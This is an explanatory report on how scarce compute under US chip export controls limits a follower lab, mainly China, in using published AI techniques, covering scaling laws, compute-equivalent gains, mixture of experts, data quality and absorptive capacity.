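# How limited compute affects what a follower can do with freely available AI ideas

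## What compute does in AI development and how access to it was restricted

Developers of large AI models publish much of what they know about building them. Research papers describe model designs and training methods, public repositories contain working code, and some companies release finished models for public download. Using these methods at full scale takes thousands of specialised chips, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China. A Chinese lab can therefore read the same papers as an American lab but have far less computing power to apply them.

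That situation raises two questions. Does knowing a technique help a lab that doesn't have enough compute (the computing power used for AI) to use it? And does the shortage push that lab to invent different techniques? Both questions apply to any leader (the lab or country with the most capable models) and any follower (one that trails the leader and learns from its published work). The main case is China under US export controls. The second question is complicated by the fact that followers publish too, so the leader can usually read about whatever they invent under scarcity.

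"Freely available" here means cheap to copy. A paper, a piece of code or a model with open weights (parameters published for anyone to download and run) costs almost nothing to duplicate, and one lab's copy doesn't prevent another lab from making its own. Each chip, by contrast, has to be manufactured and can do only one job at a time. To use what it has copied, a lab needs chips to train or run models, and it needs absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise, assimilate and apply knowledge produced elsewhere. The term excludes the many methods that leading labs keep to themselves.

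US export controls on AI have mostly covered hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes the rules, controls chips and the machines that make them. Its one attempt to go further was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would also have covered certain model weights. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

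### FLOP and chips

Developers count compute in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. The similar term FLOPS means floating-point operations per second, and it measures a chip's speed rather than the amount of work a job takes. People also count compute in chips or chip-hours, which is closer to what a lab buys.

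Nearly all the arithmetic in a large model is matrix multiplication, which suits graphics processing units (GPUs) because they do many small calculations at once. In 2017, Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, added circuits designed for this work. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), the first version multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third in every tick of the chip's clock, a total of 64 multiply-and-add steps, or 128 operations.

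The same researchers found that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI, doubled every 1.43 years on Nvidia's datacentre GPUs. Memory size and bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor) took more than three years to double. If the arithmetic trend holds, a buyer limited to three-year-old chips gets less than a quarter of the arithmetic speed per chip that a buyer of new ones gets.

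A chip's usefulness for AI depends on the speed of its memory and of its links to other chips, as well as on its arithmetic speed. The arithmetic circuits sit idle while they wait for numbers to arrive from memory, and a large training run spreads one model over many chips that keep exchanging intermediate results. US regulators have limited different ones of these three speeds at different times, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips for China that fell just within the limits then in force.

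### Where the compute goes

Labs use training compute to produce the final model. They use experiment compute to try out ideas beforehand, mostly in smaller runs, many of which produce nothing useful. They use inference compute to run finished models for paying customers or their own staff. The same chips can often do all of this work, so when a lab with a fixed stock uses more GPUs to serve customers, its researchers have fewer for experiments.

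These uses overlap somewhat. In reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily after a model's initial training, the model generates many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. Generating these attempts involves the same computation as answering a customer, but it counts as part of training.

Training and inference also strain different parts of a chip. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training it processes many tokens at once, which keeps the arithmetic circuits busy. When it answers a user, it produces one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) from memory for each one. Memory bandwidth is then often the bottleneck. A chip with slow arithmetic but fast memory can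 therefore be decent for inference even if it is a poor choice for training.

### Estimating the cost of a training run

A simple rule gives the approximate compute for training a language model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from counting operations. When the model processes a token, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, adding 4 FLOP. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI popularized the rule in their 2020 paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

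The word "active" matters because a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only a few of its many sub-networks to process each token. An MoE model that has 10 billion parameters but uses only 1 billion for any given token takes about as much compute per token to train as an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters.

Training a model with 1 billion active parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 1 billion × 20 billion, or 1.2 × 10^20, FLOP under the rule. Converting that to chip time requires a chip's speed, which can be calculated from the rating used in US export rules. This rating, "total processing performance", is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review (2026) gives a rating of 15,832 for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Dividing by 16 bits yields about 990 trillion operations per second, so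 a single H100 would need about 34 hours at its rated speed. Real runs typically take two or three times as long, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

Making the model ten times larger and training it on ten times as much text takes a hundred times the compute, so the same chip would need about 140 days at its rated speed. This multiplication is the basic reason large models need large clusters.

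The rule covers one successful training run. It leaves out experiments, failed attempts and the text that a model generates during reinforcement learning, and it undercounts the compute needed to relate distant parts of very long documents. A correct training figure from this formula can therefore be far below the total compute a lab used to develop its model.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of training runs, that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Performance is usually measured by the loss, which is the model's error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. Loss typically falls smoothly as compute rises, and each tenfold increase in compute reduces it by a similar proportion, about 11 per cent in Kaplan and colleagues' fit. Improvement is therefore fairly predictable, but each further improvement takes more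 compute than the last.

These curves let a lab train a series of small models, extend the line, and estimate how a run a hundred times larger will turn out before paying for it. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a small drop may come with a large change in a particular skill or with no change that users notice. A fitted curve also describes only one combination of model design, dataset and training method, and changing any of these moves the curve.

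In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that labs could make the best use of a compute budget by scaling model size and training text in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Labs at the time were training very large models on relatively little text. Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using roughly as much compute as DeepMind had used for the earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on most tests. Any lab could adopt the finding as soon as the paper came out.

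### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare a technique with additional chips by expressing its benefit in compute. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of a technique is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. To measure it, a lab trains models without the technique at several compute budgets and plots a curve of performance against compute. It then trains a model with the technique and uses the curve to estimate how much compute a model without the technique would need to match it. If training to a certain loss takes 10^20 FLOP with the technique and 3 × 10^20 without it, the CEG is 3.

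A lab's effective compute is its compute multiplied by the gain from the techniques it uses. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and finds a technique with a gain of 3. Its effective compute rises to three tenths of the leader's. Once the leader adopts the technique too, the ratio falls back to one tenth, provided that the gain is the same at both compute budgets, which the definition does not guarantee.

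A technique's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) also depends on the test used to measure it. A technique can have a large gain on mathematics problems and almost none on translation, so a CEG means little unless the test is specified. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated CEGs for improvements that developers add after the main training run, such as better prompting or access to tools. They estimated that most of the improvements they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute.

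### The US chip controls, 2022 to 2026

The first controls restricted chips based partly on their arithmetic performance and partly on their interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower links. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes one of them, the H800, as similar to the H100 but with its link speed cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia also reduced the H800's 64-bit arithmetic performance, which matters for scientific computing but very little for AI. The main steps since then are as follows.

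- October 2022: In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS cut off China's unlicensed access to the most advanced AI chips and to the equipment for making advanced chips at home.
- October 2023: BIS cut off the H800 and its older sibling, the A800, by dropping interconnect bandwidth as a test, a change it announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Supercomputing* (2023); Nvidia (2023) listed both chips among those that now needed a licence.
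- April to July 2025: A new licence requirement, which Nvidia (2025) learned of on 9 April, cut off sales of the H20, a slower chip that the company had designed to meet the 2023 limits. In July the government reversed course and assured Nvidia that it would grant the licences.
- December 2025 to January 2026: President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the much faster H200, and BIS put this into effect with *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). This step cut off nothing new and reopened a route that the earlier rules had closed.
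- November 2026: A rule from BIS (2026) cut off unlicensed large-scale rental of advanced chips by Chinese companies in data centres outside both China and the United States.

In the 2023 package, BIS also added a limit on performance density to prevent new workarounds. It extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China wherever they take delivery, so that a foreign subsidiary could no longer buy on its parent's behalf. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the 2025 restriction also covered the MI308 from AMD, Nvidia's main US rival, and that the H20's fast connections had raised concern about its use in supercomputers.

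Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the proposed relaxation for the H200 would shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The H200 still needed a licence, but BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to US customers for domestic use, a third party in the United States had to test the chips, and the chips incurred a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country.

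The US then approved more chip sales to China than were delivered. The Commerce Department approved shipments of about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Tencent accounted for 150,000 of them and Alibaba for 75,000. Beijing restricted imports because it wanted its technology companies to use domestic processors, and Financial Express reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that on 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation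 to China.

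## How much a technique is worth at different amounts of compute

A shared technique leaves the ratio between leader and follower unchanged only if both gain equally from it. Some techniques save the same share of compute at any model size. Others are useless or even harmful at small budgets but very valuable at large ones. If most of the important techniques need a lot of compute to work, a follower that can read everything but has few chips gets much less out of its reading.

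A technique is scale-invariant if its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is about the same at every compute budget, and scale-dependent if its gain changes with the budget, usually growing as the budget grows. On a log-log graph of loss against compute, a scale-invariant technique shifts the line sideways, while a scale-dependent one changes its slope. Some papers call these techniques "compute-independent" and "compute-dependent".

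### A worked example

Suppose a technique multiplies a lab's effective compute by k·B^a, where B is the lab's own budget and k and a are constants. The lab's effective compute is then

B × k·B^a = k·B^(1+a)

If the leader's budget is 10 times the follower's, the leader has 10^(1+a) times as much effective compute, because k cancels. With a = 0, the technique is scale-invariant and the gap stays at a factor of 10. With a = 0.1, the gap widens to 10^1.1, or about 12.6. A negative a narrows the gap, to about 7.9 when a = −0.1.

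If the technique is worth a factor of 3 to the follower and a is 0.1, the leader's gain is about 3.8. The follower does three times better than it would by ignoring the paper, but it is further behind the leader than when neither lab had the technique. Because the exponents add, three independent techniques with a = 0.1 each would turn a tenfold lead into a twentyfold one.

A power law like this is only a convenient approximation. Some techniques have a gain of less than 1 below a certain compute budget, so a lab with less compute than that does better without them.

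*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT, 2025), the main study of the question, defines the gain slightly differently, as a function of the compute that the old algorithm needs. If the old algorithm needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C/f(C), where f is the gain. When f grows as C^b, the gain grows as the lab's own budget raised to the power a = b/(1−b). The difference between a and b hardly matters when b is 0.1, which gives an a of about 0.11, but it grows for larger exponents.

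### The MIT experiments

The MIT team wanted to know which inventions had produced the past decade's efficiency gains. It started with ablations, in which researchers swap one component of a finished design for an older version and measure how much more compute the altered model needs to reach the same loss. The team tested a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Transformers, introduced in 2017 and now the basis of nearly all large language models, relate each token to the earlier ones in a step called attention and can process all the tokens of a passage in parallel during training.

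Most of the components were worth less than a factor of 2. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range, gave a factor of 1.87. A modern optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) gave 1.67 over a plain older one, and rotary position embeddings, a way of encoding word order, gave 1.44 over the original method. A newer activation function gave 1.17. Different schedules for the size of the training steps changed the result by less than 5 per cent.

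These gains didn't multiply. Separate measurements of the changes since the original Transformer implied a combined factor of 3.55, but when Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute. Old components work badly with newer ones, so reverting them one at a time exaggerates what each is worth. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T. A follower that combines the gains reported in ten papers will overestimate the total for the same reason.

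The team also compared the modern Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. At small scale, making all the changes from LSTM to modern Transformer together produced a gain of 7.9, while multiplying the gains from the individual changes gives 21.7.

To see whether these gains change with compute, the researchers trained Transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million. Text is never fully predictable, so they subtracted an estimate of the loss that no model can remove and fitted a power law to the rest. The remaining loss scaled as compute to the power −0.093 for the modern Transformer and −0.089 for one with the older components, so the changes since 2017 barely changed how quickly loss falls as compute grows.

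The LSTM's exponent was only −0.067. Ten times the compute therefore cuts an LSTM's removable loss by about 14 per cent, and a Transformer's by about 19 per cent. In the notation of the worked example, a is about 0.39. Once both labs had switched to Transformers, a leader with ten times the follower's compute would be ahead by a factor of about 24 in LSTM-equivalent compute, though the follower would still have gained a great deal from switching.

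The other scale-dependent change is the switch to the Chinchilla rule for dividing a budget between model size and text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any additional compute into a bigger model. The two rules give similar results at small budgets and different results at large ones. By the MIT paper's formula, the gain from switching is about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. These figures come purely from calculation, which assumes the Chinchilla curves are correct and works out how much compute the older rule would waste. Any lab could adopt the Chinchilla rule, but a lab with a small budget would save little compute by doing so.

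### From small models to 2023 budgets

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that budget, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7, and the scale-invariant techniques for 2.6. Together these multiply to 3,360, allowing for rounding. Because the gains multiply, the paper divides the credit by logarithm, which gives 88 per cent to the two scale-dependent changes. At 10^16 FLOP the total would be only about 20.

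The large figures are long extrapolations. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the curve has to hold for another five orders of magnitude. When the MIT team made the difference between the two exponents 25 per cent larger or smaller, keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The first version of the paper gave 6,930, about twice the current 3,360. The finding that scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain survived these variations and deserves more trust than the exact total.

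Better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the gap between the slopes, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. The passages in these experiments were also only 128 tokens long, much shorter than the text language models usually handle today.

The study leaves out much of what labs now work on. The team did not vary the training data, included no techniques from after 2023, and excluded reinforcement learning and the reasoning models that came from it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is probably scale-dependent too. This training strengthens successful attempts, so a model that almost never succeeds has almost nothing to learn from, and small models tend to level off at lower performance than large ones. But nobody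 has published a curve showing how the gain from this training changes with compute, and Forethought acknowledges that its claim is uncertain.

The figures of 20 and 3,360 come from compute budgets that differ by a factor of more than a million. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has a much smaller disadvantage. Even for the switch to Transformers, by far the largest scale-dependent change in the study, the fitted slopes imply that the leader's gain would be about 2.4 times the follower's.

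The measured gain from a technique also depends on the baseline. Leader and follower have both used Transformers for years, so the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs brings neither of them anything new, even though it keeps growing as models get larger. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to make exponential progress when compared with an LSTM and no progress when compared with an ordinary Transformer. For a follower, the important question now is how the gains from techniques that are still spreading change with compute.

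### Sorting techniques by how they scale

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago tried to sort individual techniques into the two classes. They estimated each technique's gain from published results, then tested five techniques with nanoGPT, a small open-source implementation of OpenAI's GPT-2. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They measured compute in training steps, since every step used about the same amount of compute for a given model size.

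| Technique | What it does | Class | Gain from literature | Gain at ~50M | Gain at ~110M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Processes all tokens in parallel using attention | Scale-dependent | 20–50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Uses a few of many sub-networks per token | Scale-dependent | 7–11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | Relates each token to only some earlier ones | Scale-dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
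| Multi-query attention | Shrinks the model's stored record of earlier tokens | Scale-dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Encodes word order by rotating vectors | Scale-invariant | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps internal values in a stable range | Scale-invariant | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less memory traffic | Scale-invariant | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
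| The three scale-invariant techniques together | | | | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The combined gain of up to about 3.5 is the paper's main evidence that a lab with little compute can still make progress. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware restrictions may slow a country down but can't prevent all the improvement from better algorithms. The scale-dependent techniques hurt the smaller model and were nearly neutral in the larger one. The researchers take this as support for their classification.

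The three supposedly scale-invariant techniques lost about half of their combined gain when the model roughly doubled in size. Taken literally, this means a negative value of a, which would favour the follower. But the drop may be an effect of the short training, since a larger model stopped after the same number of steps is further from finished. The gains from the scale-dependent techniques never rose above 1, so the tests show these techniques becoming less harmful but don't show a benefit. The result for sparse attention also looks inconsistent, because it finished with a lower loss than the unmodified larger model (3.418 against 3.542). Under the paper's own definition that should give a gain of at least 1, but the table lists 0.964. Two model sizes this close together also can't establish a trend.

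The argument relies more on the estimates from the literature. For the Transformer, the researchers used the original 2017 translation results, in which the new design matched or beat rival systems with between a twentieth and a fiftieth of the training compute. Those runs used around 10^19 FLOP. The MIT team's extrapolated curve gives a gain of about 77 times at 2017 budgets, which is within a factor of four of those results. The tasks differ and the estimates are rough, but this agreement is mildly reassuring after an extrapolation of about two orders of magnitude. The curve has no comparable check at 2023 budgets.

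A FLOP-based measure of gain can miss savings in training time. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic as ordinary attention, so its FLOP-based gain is about 1, but it cut training time for the larger nanoGPT model from 484 to 320 minutes. For a follower that is short of chips, the relevant measure is chip-hours, which FlashAttention reduced by about a third in this run.

Josephson (2025), one of the group, drew a different lesson from this work in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a newsletter piece for Epoch AI. He guesses that scale-dependent techniques account for perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative historical gain. If so, hardware controls would slow a follower mainly by making it harder to find and confirm the big breakthroughs. The evidence is consistent with both the paper's emphasis that some progress survives a shortage of compute and Josephson's that this is a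 small share of the total.

### The dispute over mixture of experts

The two groups disagree most about mixture of experts (MoE), which large-model developers rely on today, including DeepSeek in its V3 model. Sanderson and colleagues class it as scale-dependent, with a gain of 7 to 11, while the MIT team treats it as a constant factor of 2. A constant gain would not change the ratio between leader and follower, but a gain that grows with compute would add to the leader's advantage.

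Neither group ran its own test of MoE. The estimate of 7 comes from a published comparison between an MoE model and an ordinary (dense) model with the same compute per token. The estimate of 11 is only the ratio of reported GPU-hours between Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, and the researchers acknowledge that these models also differed in their chips and many other techniques. The MIT figure also comes from earlier studies, several of which found a gain of about 2 or less. Gundlach and colleagues say that MoE is hard to measure in small models and that newer ways of scaling it, from after their cut-off, might well be scale-dependent.

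*Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) has since filled some of the gap with larger experiments, training more than 2,000 models with up to 6.6 billion total parameters. With 10 or 20 million active parameters, MoE models did not beat dense ones in any configuration. From 50 million upwards, even poorly configured MoE models often did. When the researchers trained the 10-million models on 20 times more text and the 20-million models on 5 times more, the results came to resemble those at 50 million, so the threshold seems to depend on total compute, not model size. The largest Transformer in the MIT scaling runs had 29 million parameters, so if the MIT team had tried MoE at that size with an ordinary amount of text, it would probably have found no gain.

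The best evidence on the slope comes from *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by the Ling team at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. The team trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and measured "efficiency leverage", the CEG of an MoE model over a dense one. At each budget, from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, they varied the activation ratio (the share of experts that process each token) while holding the compute per token constant. Leverage rose as the activation ratio fell and, for a fixed ratio, as the budget grew.

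Their fitted formula predicts a gain of just over 7 at 10^22 FLOP for a model that activates 3.1 per cent of its experts. To check this, the team trained Ling-mini-beta, an MoE model with 17.5 billion parameters of which 0.85 billion are active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. It trained both on the same trillion tokens. The MoE model had a slightly lower final loss and did slightly better on downstream tests, using about a seventh of the compute.

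The fitted coefficients also imply that, at that activation ratio, the gain grows roughly as compute to the power 0.1, the same exponent as in the worked example. So a tenfold lead in compute becomes a lead of about 12.6 times in effective compute. But the follower keeps most of the benefit. If the gain is 7 at 10^22 FLOP, it is about 5.5 at 10^21 and still above 4 at 10^20. A lab with a hundredth of the leader's compute therefore still has strong reason to use MoE, even though it works best at scale.

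The exponent has some support, because the team fitted its formula to gains below 6 and the formula predicted the higher ones well. The Ling-mini-beta comparison, at about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, confirms the size of the gain at one budget but is little evidence for the exponent. Forethought, which argues against the constant factor of 2, cites an earlier MoE study that estimated a gain of 20 at 10^20 FLOP, more than four times what the Ling formula gives there. In both studies the gain grows with compute, but their estimates of its size are incompatible.

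Theory offers the MIT position some support. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same scaling exponents for MoE as for dense models when size means active parameters. It also adds an overhead for choosing which experts handle each token, which moves the point at which one design overtakes the other. If that is right, the gain from MoE would climb while the overhead fades and then flatten out. The gain could therefore depend on scale in every experiment so far but be roughly constant at the leader's budgets, at a level well above 2.

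Over the range researchers have measured, the evidence suggests that the gain from a technique grows with compute, but the exponent is small enough that a tenfold difference in compute doesn't change the gain much. No public experiment shows whether this growth continues at the amount of compute used for today's largest models.

Counting only FLOP also makes MoE look better than it is. The chips must hold all the experts in memory, even though each token uses only a few, and must pass tokens to one another to reach the right experts. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports that using a smaller share of the model per token lowered the achievable loss at all five compute budgets tested, while the best total size went up. As its title implies, the design with the best loss per FLOP may not be the best one for a given set of chips. This is a practical problem for Chinese labs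 because the first US controls limited the speed of links between chips, and a technique that saves arithmetic by moving more data between chips relies on that speed.

### Better data as an alternative explanation

Much of the efficiency that researchers credit to algorithms may come from better training text, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Researchers usually label any gain that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress", so the label also covers gains from the shift from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and to synthetic text written by other models. Developers use much of this newer text to teach models the skills they want. The visible changes in model design look too modest to explain the measured gains. Millidge adds that real algorithmic change has recently begun to matter more, and mentions reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's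 attention design and the optimiser Muon.

The MIT study can't settle this because it measures loss on held-out text, and losses on different collections of text aren't comparable. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han avoided this problem by scoring models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. At the largest budget, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was worth a factor of 12.0, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was worth a factor of 3.7. Updating both was worth a factor of about 15, well short of the 44 that multiplying the two factors would give.

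The figure of 3.7 fits the MIT result that design changes after the original Transformer add little at small scale. It also has the same weakness, since a study at 10^19 FLOP can't detect gains that appear only with more compute. Patel and Han acknowledge this, and think model research mainly helped by making very large runs possible, keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. They did little tuning of the recipes, and different benchmarks would have favored different data. They also left out synthetic data and newly collected material, which are a large part of what leading labs now pay for.

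They suspect that data quality matters less in large models. Bad text uses up a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can absorb nearly everything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large training run has to repeat it many times, with diminishing returns. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper Forethought cites, goes further and claims that the benefit of filtering falls as compute rises, until the best policy is not to filter at all.

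That would be a technique with a negative a, which would help a follower. One reason to expect this is that, under the Chinchilla rule, a lab with a tenth of the compute trains on only about a third as much text. It can therefore be more selective than the leader, which runs out of the best material sooner.

If data explain most of the progress, a follower's position also depends on whether those data are public. Some are, such as UltraFineWeb, the 2025 entry in Patel and Han's comparison, which any lab can download. In their experiment, a follower that used the new text with a six-year-old recipe would have done much better than one that used the old text with a new recipe. But the leading American labs don't publish their own training data. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data-related costs, including practice problems and simulated tasks for reinforcement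 learning. A follower that learns from a paper that such data help still has to make or buy its own.

Chip controls don't stop a company from hiring experts to write and grade problems, so money can close part of this gap. But generating synthetic text takes inference compute that a follower could have used for something else. Epoch AI thinks that data quality and scale dependence both played a large part in past progress, and doubts that either explains it alone. It leans towards data as the explanation for the most recent progress, because capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little.

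## What it takes to test and absorb a published technique

The gain reported for a published technique was measured on somebody else's model. Before a lab puts the technique into its own model, it has to test whether the gain carries over, which takes researchers, engineers and chips. For a follower that can read every paper, this testing often takes more resources than any other part of using a published technique.

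### Absorptive capacity and complementary assets

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal set out the idea of absorptive capacity in a 1990 paper. They argued that a firm can use outside knowledge only if it already knows a good deal about the subject, and that it gets much of this background from its own research. A firm's research therefore produces inventions and also helps the firm understand other people's. This second benefit helps explain why firms pay for research that their rivals can copy.

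The ability to absorb new techniques depends on earlier investment. A firm that has kept up with a field can judge the next development, while one that stopped investing early may not notice it or may find it too expensive to catch up. Cohen and Levinthal called this outcome "lockout" and thought it most likely in fast-moving fields.

In 1986, David Teece took up the related question of why inventors so often lose money on inventions that make their imitators rich. He argued that to profit from an invention, a firm also needs complementary assets, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service. When an idea is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the assets that are hard to copy. One of his examples was EMI, a British company that introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s and lost the market to competitors such as General Electric within a decade.

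Compute could count as part of absorptive capacity or as a complementary asset. If it is part of absorptive capacity, a shortage reduces what a lab can learn. The lab runs fewer experiments, so its researchers get less practice and judge later papers less well, and new chips don't immediately fix this. If compute is only a complementary asset, the follower's researchers understand everything the leader's do but can't use it yet, and chips from any source would close much of the gap quickly. Teece's argument also implies that the leader profits from the follower's inventions, since the leader can copy them and run them on more chips.

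It makes the most sense to classify compute by its use. Experiment compute is part of absorptive capacity, because a lab learns whether a technique works by testing it. Training and inference compute are mostly complementary assets, although engineers also learn things from a very large training run that they couldn't learn from small experiments. A follower that has kept enough chips for research should therefore be able to make good use of a large delivery of chips within months, while one that has spent years using all its chips to serve customers probably can't.

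Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli applied the idea of absorptive capacity to weapons in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). They compared Germany's imitation of British battleships before the First World War with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Germany could rely on general industrial skills, but modern weapons are so complex that much of the knowledge needed to build them exists only as experience within large organisations. Gilli and Gilli argue that this is why espionage helped China much less than people assumed. China had particular difficulty with jet engines.

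A language-model technique is easier to copy than a jet engine. The code runs on any suitable machine, and a lab can often tell within hours whether its copy reproduces the published curve. Keeping thousands of chips working together for months is more like building a jet engine, because engineers learn much of it by doing it. But China's best labs have already learned it. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have both trained models with a trillion parameters or more, so they are probably limited more by chips than by skill.

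### From paper to product

A technique usually goes through six steps before customers use it, and the steps need different things.

| Step | Skill | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Filling in details that the paper leaves out | A few chips for hours or days |
| Tune | Finding good settings for both the new method and the old one | Many small runs |
| Test at increasing scale | Choosing the sizes and telling a trend from noise | Mostly the cost of the largest runs |
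| Integrate | Making the method work with software that splits a model over many chips | Few operations, but many chips at once |
| Train | Monitoring the run and recovering from faults | One very large run |
| Serve | Writing fast inference software | Grows with the number of users |

The effect of tuning is easy to underestimate. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared eleven optimisers, including AdamW, the standard choice for language models. They found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe from GPT-3 could double the training speed of a 100-million-parameter model. A researcher who tested a new optimiser against the untuned recipe could therefore report a twofold speedup even if the new optimiser offered no improvement.

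Good settings for one method can also be bad for another. In the same study, the optimiser Lion worked best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) of about 0.6, against about 0.1 for AdamW. To compare the optimisers fairly, the researchers tuned each one by adjusting one setting at a time until no change helped, and repeated this for six combinations of model size and amount of text. They used 128 of Google's TPU chips, which they estimated were equivalent to roughly 12 H100s. A university can afford that, so a lack of compute doesn't explain why so many papers are published without this tuning.

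### Techniques that look weak in small tests

Some techniques help only above a certain scale, and a lab that can't reach that scale may discard them. Suppose a technique's gain is (B/10^18)^0.1, where B is the compute budget in FLOP. A lab that tests it at 10^17 FLOP measures a gain of 0.79 and concludes that the technique wastes a fifth of its compute. At 10^24 FLOP the gain would be about 4. The gain from mixture of experts follows roughly this pattern in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

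A careful lab could look for the trend. In this example the gain rises from 0.63 at 10^16 FLOP to 0.79 at 10^17. But real measurements are noisy, and poor tuning can easily hide a difference of this size. Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two optimisers can flip late in a run, as the learning rate falls, so stopping a test early to save compute can give the wrong answer.

The amount of hardware can even determine which method performs best. In a benchmark that Semenov and colleagues published at about the same time, the optimisers Mars and AdEMAMix beat Muon, a recent rival to AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat Mars, and they attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes between two updates of its parameters. Semenov's team did its most thorough tuning with at most 100,000 tokens per batch, apparently on one to eight H100s,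 while Wen's used at least 400,000. Mars and AdEMAMix average out noise, which is worst in small batches. This is only one side's explanation, and the two teams also chose learning rates differently. If it is correct, a competent lab with eight chips would have rejected a method that works better on a larger cluster.

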